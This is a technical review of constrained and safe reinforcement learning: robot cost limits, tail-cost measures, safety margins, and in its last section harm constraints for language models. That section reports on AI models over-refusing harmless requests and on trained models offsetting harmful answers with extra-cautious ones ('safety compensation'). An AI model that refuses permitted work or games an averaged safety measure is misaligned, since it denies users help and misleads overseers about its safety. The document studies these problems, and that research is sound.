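| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 42 |
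| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 17 |
| C3PO | 86% | −0.04 | −0.06 | 7.3 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | −1.5 | 9.3 |

CPO's return is negative because the reward in this task also depends on whether the robot moves towards or away from the goal. A robot that never moved would score about 0, which is better than CPO.

Return falls steadily down the table as violations become rarer, which suggests a trade-off, but CPO's safety doesn't explain its poor return. C3PO had the same share of violation-free episodes, a lower average cost and a higher return. SB-TRPO was much safer than PPO-Lagrangian and had a slightly lower return, and the difference in their safe rewards is small compared with the variation between runs.

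Safe reward counts every episode with a violation as zero, whether it had one unsafe step or 500. An agent with negative returns could therefore improve its score by causing more violations. If CPO had touched a hazard in every episode, its safe reward would have risen from −1.3 to 0. The measure is only useful alongside the share of violation-free episodes.

The best evidence that CPO gets stuck comes from the circle task, where a car earns more reward by driving fast around a large circle but must stay between two boundaries. SB-TRPO and CPO both avoided violations in 99% of episodes, but SB-TRPO's safe reward was 7.5, compared with 0.96 for CPO. Videos showed the CPO car moving back and forth near the centre, which clearly wasn't necessary to stay within the boundaries.

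CPO doesn't always get stuck, though. In one of the speed-limit tasks, a hopping robot trained with CPO had no violations and a safe reward of 880, about the same as SB-TRPO's 860. A robot can respect a speed limit by moving more slowly and still make progress, whereas avoiding obstacles may keep it away from the goal altogether. The speed-limit tasks may also be easier to learn because the cost in the navigation tasks stays at 0 until the robot touches something, so it gets no warning of a near miss.

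The comparison may favour SB-TRPO somewhat. Wagner and colleagues chose β after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9 on two of the eight tasks, but ran the other methods with default settings apart from the limit. They also removed the critics, the networks that predict future return and cost, from SB-TRPO but not from its rivals. On Point Goal, putting the critics back raised SB-TRPO's return from 2.4 to 5.0 and its cost from 18 to 25. But removing them from CPO made no clear difference, so critics don't explain why it did so badly.

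In the tests of β, higher values led to more violation-free episodes but less reward, in a nearly straight-line trade-off. This counts against the argument that a positive limit confuses the specification of the problem with a training setting. In theory, β affects only how an agent approaches zero cost. In these experiments it also affected how safe the agent was when training stopped, so someone who chooses β is also choosing how much harm to accept. Longer training would weaken this effect if costs kept falling. On one button-pressing task, SB-TRPO's reward and cost both kept improving when training lasted more than twice as long.

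Neither SB-TRPO nor CPO would be acceptable on Point Goal if every violation were a catastrophe. SB-TRPO had a violation in 32% of episodes and CPO in 14%. If episodes are independent, the chance of getting through ten of them without a violation is about 2% for SB-TRPO and 22% for CPO. SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 means about 56 unsafe steps in each episode that had a violation. An engineer would have to reject both policies for a robot that works near people, regardless of the higher safe reward. The comparison is more informative about milder harms and about which algorithms are worth improving.

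### Changing the limit on the same task

To measure how much a stricter limit reduces return, researchers have to vary the limit and keep the rest of the task the same, not just compare algorithms at one limit. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OmniPiano* with simulated robot hands that learn to play the piano. They scored the playing with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if the hands press most of the required keys and few wrong ones.

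In the relevant test, four hands played "The Great Gate of Kiev" from Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*. The cost at each step was the amount by which the motors' total power exceeded a threshold. The limits on the summed cost were 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, which allow an average excess of 0.006, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.2 per step over the piece's 720 steps. Xu and colleagues trained CPO and another algorithm, CUP, three times at each limit, with 5 million steps per run. CUP adjusts each policy update to satisfy an estimate of the constraint.

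With CPO, the hands earned less reward and played less accurately under the two stricter limits than under the two looser ones. With CUP, loosening the limit didn't consistently help, and the loosest limit led to the lowest average F1 at the end of training. Both algorithms finished above the strictest limit of 4.32.

The limit itself is unlikely to explain CUP's result. Every policy that meets a limit of 43.2 also meets a limit of 144, so raising the limit can't lower the best available return. F1 isn't exactly what the agent maximises, and with only three runs chance could have had a large effect, but CUP most likely didn't find the best policy it was allowed to use. A real trade-off would produce a result like CPO's, but so would CPO having more trouble learning under strict limits, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

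The type of constraint also mattered. Xu and colleagues ran six further comparisons with two to four hands. In some, certain finger joints had to stay within the middle half of their range. Compared with PPO without a constraint, CPO and an algorithm that switches between improving return and reducing cost both lowered the cost there without losing reward or accuracy. Under limits on power, the algorithms lowered the cost but played worse. This makes sense because a finger can often reach the same key in a different posture, but playing fast passages takes power. So a constraint may barely reduce performance if it rules out behaviour that the task doesn't need.

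On the same piece, agents with four hands earned less reward and had more trouble reducing their power cost than agents with two or three. In principle, an agent could leave the extra hands idle if it could keep them out of the way. Even without a safety constraint, extra hands didn't consistently improve the playing, so learning to control them was at least part of the problem.

### Robots that follow instructions

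Vision-language-action models are a more recent test of whether safety has to reduce task success. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to fetch a cup, and output a robot's movements. SafeVLA trains such a model by reinforcement learning with safety constraints. *VLSA* (2025) says SafeVLA improves safety effectively but objects that it has no explicit mechanism for enforcing a boundary once the robot is in use, so safety still depends on the model's output.

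*ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a different way to train these models. A critic learns from camera images to estimate which situations the robot can still get out of safely. In those situations, training maximises reward, and near the edge of the safe region it concentrates on recovery. A multiplier, by contrast, weighs reward against cost everywhere, even where the robot is in no danger. A second model provides the critic's training signal by scoring the safety of images against written criteria, so people don't have to label the cost of every step.

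Across five sets of navigation and handling tasks, this method lowered the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 13 percentage points. This shows that a robot can become both safer and more successful when the earlier training method left room to improve both, as SafeVLA did. Both methods constrain harm, though, and a robot with no constraint might still complete more tasks than either.

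### Why a robot gives up its task

A robot may complete too few tasks under a strict limit because the trade-off is unavoidable, because its model is poor, or because training got stuck on a poor policy. These causes need different remedies, and raising the limit directly addresses only the first.

**A poor model** is the easiest to detect, because the robot's predictions won't match what happens. The delivery robot whose model assumed nobody would step aside predicted 3 contacts and made 0.75. An engineer who sees such a gap should improve the predictions before changing the limit. But this check only works if the robot moves. A frozen robot makes no contacts and gathers no evidence that its predictions are too pessimistic, so someone may have to steer it through the crowd or test its predictions on recordings of pedestrians.

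An optimiser is stuck if another method finds a better policy under the same limit. The car that moved back and forth near the centre of its circle is an example. Engineers can try a different algorithm, a lower β, or a starting policy that already does the task. If they raise the limit instead, they accept more harm to make up for a weakness in the algorithm, and the higher limit may stay in place after the algorithm improves.

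**An unavoidable trade-off** is the hardest to establish. Finding one better policy shows that a loss was avoidable, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it was unavoidable, because another algorithm may succeed. The delivery robot is an exception because its three choices and their outcomes are known. With a limit of 1 contact or less, it gives up 6 units of return for every contact it avoids, and a better model or algorithm can't change that without a new route. Whether those contacts are worth avoiding depends on how bad a contact is.

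The causes can also occur together. For example, a critic that exaggerates danger everywhere is a poor model, and it can also leave the optimiser with no useful direction for improvement. On Point Goal, better algorithms have raised the return available at a given level of safety, but none of the 12 methods came close to avoiding violations in every episode. Nobody yet knows how much of the task a robot would have to give up to achieve that.

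## Which measure to limit, and at what level

How much of its task a robot has to give up also depends on what the limit applies to. Suppose a policy has no cost in 90 of every 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, so it easily meets a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses this example to show that a limit on average cost, J_C, does not cap the cost of any single episode. A policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode would have the same J_C, and a multiplier that responds to average cost would treat the two policies alike.

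### Four kinds of limit

Let C be the total cost of one episode, so that J_C is the average of C.

| What the limit applies to | Condition | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | J_C ≤ d | wear, energy use, scratches |
| Chance of a bad episode | P(C > b) ≤ p | a flat battery, damage beyond repair |
| Tail cost | average of the worst 10% of episodes ≤ d | harm that gets worse as it piles up in one episode |
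| Every step | c_t ≤ b at every step, with certainty | speed near people, force of a grip |

An average suits harms that simply add up. Two scratches on one trip and none on the next are about as bad as one on each.

A limit on the chance of a bad episode suits harm that barely worsens past a threshold. Once the battery is flat, the robot is stranded, and a larger shortfall hardly matters. For most other harms, severity past the threshold does matter, and this limit ignores it. In the example, 10% of episodes have a cost above 25, and the figure would still be 10% if each of those episodes had a cost of 1,000.

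Wachi and colleagues' survey describes a common constraint that limits the probability of entering any unsafe state. This probability is hard to optimise directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps per episode instead, which is never smaller than the probability. The substitute can be much stricter. If a robot enters a danger zone in 1% of episodes and stays there for 20 steps each time, the probability is 0.01 but the expected number is 0.2.

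Tail cost, or CVaR, measures how bad the worst episodes are. Tetteh and Fleming run a policy for 100 episodes and average the ten highest costs. The uneven policy has a tail cost of 100 and the steady one a tail cost of 10. Tail cost suits a delivery robot, because bumping into the same person thirty times is worse than bumping into thirty people once each.

Because cost can't be negative, tail cost defined this way is at most ten times the average, and the uneven policy reaches that maximum. A tail cost of at most 25 guarantees that the average is at most 25 and that at least 90% of episodes have a cost of at most 25. A limit on tail cost is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on average cost.

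A limit on every step suits harm that can happen in a moment. The threshold can change from step to step, as speed limits change along a road. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the total cost of every episode can also be written as a limit on each step, where the threshold is whatever remains of the episode's limit. They add that requiring constraints to hold with certainty usually lowers the reward.

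A theorem that guarantees safety "with high probability" does not necessarily limit the cost of the worst episodes. In Vignola and colleagues' work, the probability refers to randomness in learning and in sampling models of the environment, and the limit still applies only to expected cost.

### Safe on average, unsafe in the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming measured tail cost for five standard algorithms on PointGoal1, a version of the Point Goal navigation task that Wagner and colleagues used. The limit was 25, and each figure is an average of three or four training runs. SAC-Lagrangian combines a multiplier with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience.

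| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the limit on average, and it earned little return. Its worst 10% of episodes still had an average cost of 139, more than five times the limit. Those episodes account for 73% of its total cost, and the other 90% averaged less than 6. On two harder tasks, tail costs ranged from 246 to 455.

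Requiring a tail cost of at most 25 is strict. A policy with a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 would fail, since its tail cost would be about 38 if its costs were normally distributed. But tail costs above 100 would fail almost any reasonable version of the test.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, a task where the robot presses buttons:

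- A critic predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation. The robot pursues reward where it can, and otherwise reduces the predicted violation.
- The agent sees its remaining cost budget and receives a penalty once it has overspent.
- The multiplier responds to the worst of the ten most recent episodes, or to their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A critic predicts a whole range of possible future costs for each action, and the penalty depends on the upper end of that range.

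All four failed. As the penalties grew, return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero while tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two families tested had returns near zero and tail costs between 200 and 420.

A real trade-off between safety and performance can't fully explain this. A robot that stayed still on PointGoal1 would also earn about nothing, but it should have little or no cost because the obstacles there don't move. These policies apparently did worse than that. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot needs to go, so a penalty discourages useful behaviour along with dangerous behaviour. That could explain the lost return, but the high tail costs suggest that training also failed to find even the obvious safe policy of staying still.

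Noisy estimates may have contributed. The worst 10% of ten episodes is a single episode, so one unlucky episode can change the multiplier a lot. *BCPPO* (2026), which proposes another method for controlling tail cost, cites earlier work showing that the noise in policy updates based on sampled tails can grow in proportion to 1 divided by the tail's share of episodes. That factor is 10 for the worst 10% and 100 for the worst 1%.

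### Where tail control worked

Results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming tested a method they call OQ-SAC. It uses the fourth kind of critic from the list above, and while gathering data it shifts its actions towards ones that might be rewarding and safe. The table gives return and tail cost, again with a limit of 25.

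| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868, 0 | 3,255, 597 | 3,146, 581 |
| Hopper | 877, 1.0 | 1,164, 97 | 517, 18 |
| Ant | 2,656, 0.9 | 2,909, 6.1 | 171, 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617, 10.7 | 1,273, 6.8 | 551, 54 |

OQ-SAC met the tail limit in every training run on three of the tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it removed the whole tail but reduced the return by about a tenth. A version that penalised only average cost also met the tail limit in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, so training against the tail wasn't necessary on those two tasks. On four navigation tasks, neither OQ-SAC nor the two multiplier methods met the tail limit.

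Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. On HalfCheetah, all 200 test episodes of one OQ-SAC policy were within the limit, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, which has more hazards than PointGoal1, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

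A policy that meets the tail limit must by definition keep at least 90% of its episodes within 25, so part of this result is guaranteed. The more informative finding is that safe episodes can earn a high return on one task and almost none on another. This is probably because a running robot can stay within the limit by slowing down a little, whereas a navigating robot meets a new layout of obstacles each time.

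The evidence can't confirm that reason. Every task on which some method controlled the tail was a locomotion task, every task on which none did was a navigation task, and the two groups differ in many ways. Tetteh and Fleming therefore varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each setting:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within the limit | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
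| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

No setting met the tail limit, even with one hazard. The weight on cost was 0.06 throughout, so a heavier weight might have worked in the easier rooms. The share of safe episodes isn't enough on its own. In the run with two hazards, only six of the 100 episodes exceeded the limit, but their costs must have averaged at least 177 to produce the run's tail cost.

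Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge these gaps and note that each tail estimate rests on only ten episodes. Their results are good evidence that researchers should report tail cost alongside the average, but weaker evidence about which tasks allow a low tail cost, because another algorithm might succeed where the ones tested failed.

### Unsafe steps in a row

In the worst navigation episodes, the robot built up cost over a large part of the episode, not just in a brief contact with a hazard. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure of such long violations during training. They compare two paths with similar total costs, one with 8 unsafe steps in a row and the other with never more than 3. They consider the first more harmful, and also less useful for learning, because the second stays near the edge of the unsafe area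 and shows the agent where that edge is.

Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of training episodes.
3. Average over the batches in each third of training. Eckel and colleagues average only the worst 10% of batches.

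In a 50-step episode, runs of 8 and 3 would give 0.16 and 0.06.

EMCC can distinguish algorithms that have the same cost rate. In one test, the agent had to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC (a method that limits tail cost) both had a cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC had much longer violations.

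A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. On another version of the circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training, 0.18, because it drove straight through the forbidden area in every episode. It spent 9 of 50 steps there each time, although the limit was 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

Batch size also affects comparisons between algorithms, because step 2 takes the highest value in a batch. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch on the circle tasks, while the other algorithms collected one. The worst of ten episodes will usually be worse than a single episode, so EMCC puts algorithms with larger batches at a disadvantage. CPO had the lower score despite this disadvantage, which strengthens that result. On a similar Safety Gymnasium task, TRPO-Lagrangian scored worse than SAC-Lagrangian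 despite having half the cost rate, and batch size may explain part of the difference.

Whether a long violation is worse than several short ones depends on the harm. Heat and pressure do more damage the longer they last. But for a delivery robot, leaning against one person for ten time steps is probably better than hitting ten people for one time step each.

### A limit for each task

Choosing a measure still leaves the number. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, set a separate limit on average cost for each task, with higher limits for harder tasks. They also tried a limit of 20 on every task. These are the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, trained with the true costs:

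| Task | Task-specific limit | Return with that limit | Return with a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

With a limit of 20, none of the four methods Li and colleagues compared earned more than 1.9 on Push or 2.62 on Button. They conclude that a uniform limit is uninformative because it is too loose to matter on easy tasks and too tight for any method to do well on hard ones. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) also warns that arbitrarily small limits can produce policies that fail at their task.

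This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but Wagner and colleagues' complaint about limits that depend on what an algorithm can achieve applies here. If an unsafe step does the same damage on every task, it isn't more acceptable on Button just because Button is harder.

The table is more useful as a record of how much the return rises when more harm is allowed. On Walker2d, 15 more unsafe steps per episode raised the return by 0.6%, so a designer should keep the lower limit unless those steps are nearly harmless. On Push, 15 more raised it by a factor of 2.6, so the higher limit may be worth the extra harm. To decide, the designer needs the returns at several limits and a judgement from outside the experiment about how bad an unsafe step is. Where harm stops mattering past a known point, as in the saturation argument, the designer can set the limit from that point without comparing returns.

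### Learning the limit from comparisons

Sometimes people can recognise unsafe driving but nobody can write down the cost function or the limit. Li and colleagues' method learns both from a person who watches two recorded episodes, picks the safer one, and marks each as safe or unsafe.

The method gives each episode a learned cost Ĉ, the sum of the learned costs of its steps. It assumes that the probability of a person judging episode 1 safer than episode 2 is

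1/(1 + exp(Ĉ_1 − Ĉ_2)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Equal costs give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 in favour of episode 1 gives 88%. To use the safe and unsafe marks, Li and colleagues imagine an episode exactly at the limit and set its learned cost to zero. Safe episodes should then have negative learned costs and unsafe ones positive costs, and the constraint becomes an average learned cost of at most zero.

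Comparisons show the order of the episodes but little about the distances between them. Once the learned costs of two episodes differ by 5, the model already assigns 99% probability to the answer, so further training does little to widen the gap. Suppose that three episodes each have a true cost of 10, a fourth has a true cost of 100, and the limit on the average is 25. The true average is 32.5, which is above the limit. But learned costs of −1, −1, −1 and 1 put the episodes in the right order and on the right sides of zero, and their average is −0.5, so the agent would wrongly count as within the limit.

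Li and colleagues correct for this with a "dead zone". Training pushes the learned cost of an unsafe episode above some positive number δ instead of just above zero. If the fourth episode's learned cost rises to 4, the average becomes 0.25 and the agent correctly finds that it is over the limit. They prove that the dead zone always raises the learned cost of unsafe episodes, but their proof doesn't give a value for δ. On Goal, where the limit was 20, the true cost was 28.1 with δ = 0, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2.

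While the policy trains, the method adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share of episodes marked unsafe. This share measures how often episodes are unsafe, but not how unsafe they are.

With δ = 1 at the start, average costs came close to the limits on all six robot tasks. On Button, the true cost was 37.5 with a limit of 40, compared with 50.8 for a method that used the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A program, rather than people, answered up to 20,000 queries using the true costs and limits. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing limit, but not whether people's answers would contain a consistent one. When 30% of the preference labels were wrong, the learned costs on Goal were no closer to the true ones than the ordinary model's.

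The labels also don't match the constraint, because people judge single episodes, whereas the algorithm limits an average across episodes. If people would mark 10% of a policy's episodes as unsafe, the other 90% can still bring its average learned cost below zero. A limit on the share of episodes marked unsafe would match the labels more closely.

### Policies that accept any limit

A designer who wants to see how return changes with the cost limit would normally have to train a new policy for each limit. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy that takes the limit as an input. The policy learns from recorded episodes that list, for each step, the reward and cost that followed. At run time, the operator enters a target return and a cost limit, and the policy chooses actions like those that led to such results in the records.

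An earlier method of this kind, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), has trouble when the operator asks for an impossible combination, such as a very high return at a very low cost. It has no rule that puts the cost limit first. GAS adds two networks that estimate from the data the highest return achievable within the limit and the cost that goes with it. These estimates guide the policy. The networks give more weight to high returns than to low ones, but they don't simply take the maximum, because the highest return in the data may have been due to luck.

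GAS also breaks episodes into shorter segments to combine good parts of different episodes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it mainly selects better segments from the safe data and doesn't build new safe behaviour by combining safe and unsafe data.

The experiments used tight limits, at 10%, 20% and 30% of each task's maximum cost, and loose limits, at 70%, 80% and 90%. The table gives averages over eight tasks, with return as a fraction of the best return in the data and cost as a fraction of the limit. FISOR is designed for strict safety.

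| Method | Return, tight | Cost, tight | Return, loose | Cost, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CDT | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

Liu and colleagues also plotted cost at nine limits from 10% to 90%, alongside an "Ideal" line where cost equals the limit. GAS stayed below the line at every limit. CDT sometimes went above it, mostly at limits under 30%, and tended to be too cautious at looser limits.

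The label "Ideal" fits when the limit is binding, because the best policy then uses the whole allowance. On the DroneRun task with loose limits, GAS used 92% of the allowance and had a return of 0.89, while CDT used only 48% and had a lower return of 0.70.

On CarRun, checking only whether a method stays within the limit is misleading. With tight limits, GAS and CDT both had a return of 0.99, but GAS used 19% of the allowance and CDT used 99%, about five times as much. When the limits were loosened, the return of GAS stayed at 0.99, but its cost rose from roughly 4% of the maximum to roughly 55%. This is the same problem as the slack limit in the delivery example, where a second fast route caused more contacts for the same return.

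Between two policies with the same return, the one further below the limit is better, so being close to the limit is not good in itself. Return already shows whether a policy made good use of its allowance. The limit is still useful as a ceiling, and for checking whether a policy responds to the limit it is given. FISOR doesn't, since its results are the same for tight and loose limits.

These results are also averages. A policy whose cost averages 0.96 of the limit across three limits could still have exceeded one of them. An operator who sets the limit at run time would also want to know the tail cost at each setting.

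### How large a safety margin should be

An agent that can only estimate its cost has to aim below the limit d. The usual way is to train it with a lower limit d′, which leaves a margin of d − d′. Part of that margin should cover chance variation in test results.

The policy at the start of this section has an average cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. If a company tests a policy with that much variation for 100 episodes, the standard error of its measured average is 30/√100 = 3. To be about 95% confident that the true average is at most 25, the company needs a measured average of at most about 20, a margin of 5. With 1,000 episodes, the margin falls to 1.6. A policy with the same cost in every episode would need no such margin.

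The calculation can fail badly with small samples. If the company runs only ten episodes of the original policy, there is a 35% chance that none of them is a bad one. In that case, the measured average and standard deviation would both be zero, and so would the margin. Rare, severe episodes therefore require more testing, or a margin based on outside knowledge of how bad an episode can get.

More episodes don't help if the estimates used in training are biased. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated future cost as a key reason why agents break limits during training. Optimisation can make this worse, because an agent choosing actions with low estimated cost will tend to pick those whose cost it has underestimated. The proposed method stores unsafe states and adds extra cost near them.

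*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) creates a safety margin by adding a penalty to the predicted cost. The penalty is larger where the learned model is less certain, and the method adjusts its overall size during training. In theory, every policy in training is safe if the penalty is large enough to cover the model's error. This seems better than a fixed margin, since the agent is cautious in unfamiliar places without giving up return in familiar ones.

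A margin can also reduce tail cost, but it is harder to calculate how large the margin must be. Since tail cost is at most ten times the average, an average of 2.5 would guarantee a tail cost of at most 25. Tetteh and Fleming found that smaller reductions could be enough. With d′ = 10, SAC-Lagrangian had no tail cost on HalfCheetah and a return of 1,693. With d′ = 5, it had none on Hopper and a return of 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian succeeded on Hopper with d′ = 5 but failed on HalfCheetah at every setting tested. They trained each setting only once, so another run might give different results.

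Whether a lower limit has any effect depends on the algorithm. *AutoCost* (2023) describes an attempt to eliminate violations by setting a negative limit, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but lost much of its performance because it then took only steps that reduced cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero, because its multiplier rises in proportion to J_C − d. If the cost J_C is 50, lowering the limit d from 0 to −1 raises that difference only from 50 to 51.

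The margin should also depend on whether the company will test the trained policy and reject it if it fails. Spoor and colleagues found that costs can differ a lot between training runs, so a company that will deploy whatever policy its training produces needs a margin that covers this variation. If the company tests the policy and is prepared to reject it, the margin only has to cover errors in the test and differences between the test and real use.

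It helps to record the limit and the margin separately. If better testing reduces the uncertainty, engineers can raise the training limit from 20 to 23 while the real limit stays at 25. If they recorded only the 20, nobody could later tell whether it included a margin for estimation error or was the most harm they considered acceptable.

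## Harm limits and over-refusal in language models

A language model that refuses every request never gives harmful advice, but it never helps anyone. It is like the parked robot. In reinforcement learning terms, the request is the state, the answer is the action and the model is the policy. The reward measures how helpful an answer is, and the cost measures how harmful it is. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a model that does it often is an over-cautious policy.

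Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to the same request. If people judge overall quality, a single score covers both helpfulness and harm. This in effect gives harm a fixed weight, set by the raters' habits rather than by deliberate choice.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the constrained approach to this training in *Safe RLHF*. They had crowdworkers rank answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Agreement was higher on the separate rankings, at 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, than on a single overall judgement, at 62%.

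The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model, together with a label for each answer, s = +1 for harmful and s = −1 for harmless. If answer A is more harmful than answer B, the cost model learns by minimising

−log σ(C_A − C_B) − log σ(s_A C_A) − log σ(s_B C_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The first term comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and the others push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. The cost can therefore be negative, unlike in most of the earlier robot examples.

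Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. They limited the average cost instead and adjusted a multiplier during training.

Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. From the second round on, they also searched for requests that still led to harmful answers and added them to the training data. The share of harmful answers on the test requests fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's helpfulness rating from human evaluators rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

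This was a large improvement on both measures, but the limit on harm may still have reduced the gain in helpfulness. The training also rewarded helpfulness, so a model trained for helpfulness alone might have become even more helpful. Comparisons of this kind don't show how often a model refuses harmless requests.

Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one measure but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as the adjusted multiplier, as judged by the language model GPT-4. In theory, if a fixed weight equals the ideal multiplier, the best constrained policy is among those that score highest. The adjusted multiplier's advantage may therefore come from changing the weight during training, or a finer search might have found a better fixed weight.

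### When very safe answers offset harmful ones

Suppose a model's answers to two requests have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is within a limit of zero, even though the second answer is harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". A zero limit normally prevents this, but only if costs can't be negative. When they can, a model can offset harmful answers by being extremely cautious elsewhere, although lowering a harmless answer's cost from −1 to −10 makes nobody safer.

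Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. The average can be zero only if the cost model scores every answer as harmless.

In each training round, RePO separates harmless answers from harmful ones. For harmless answers it improves only helpfulness, so the model gains nothing by making them even safer. For harmful answers it also penalises cost, with a weight λ that grows with the average violation. The violation, max(C, 0), is never negative, so λ can never fall, and Peng and colleagues therefore cap it.

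RePO was tested on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. The table gives the change in average reward, the average cost, and the share of answers with a cost of zero or less.

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% |
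| Llama 3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 42% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a clear example of this offsetting. Its average cost was far below zero, yet 23% of its answers were harmful. RePO produced fewer harmful answers, but it also reached a lower average cost, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of judging answers one by one. Peng and colleagues isolated this effect better in a separate test, starting from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were harmful. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of harmful answers.

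The cost model that graded the answers in the table also guided the training. On a different set of requests, GPT-4 judged 72% of the answers from the Alpaca model trained with RePO to be safe, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF. This supports the ranking of the two methods but suggests that 96% is too high.

RePO has no separate limit on refusals. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets such a limit in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. The probability of refusal must be high for each unsafe request and low for each safe one. Because each kind of request has its own one-sided limit, a model can't meet both by refusing everything.

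### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest, a widely used test of over-refusal, has 250 harmless requests that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless but contains a violent word. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that XSTest may be getting too easy for the best models. *OR-Bench* (2024) is much larger, with 80,000 requests that models may wrongly refuse, a harder subset of 1,000, and 600 toxic requests. Both tests need the unsafe requests because a model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

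Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 models whose weights are public. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Toxic requests answered harmfully | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |

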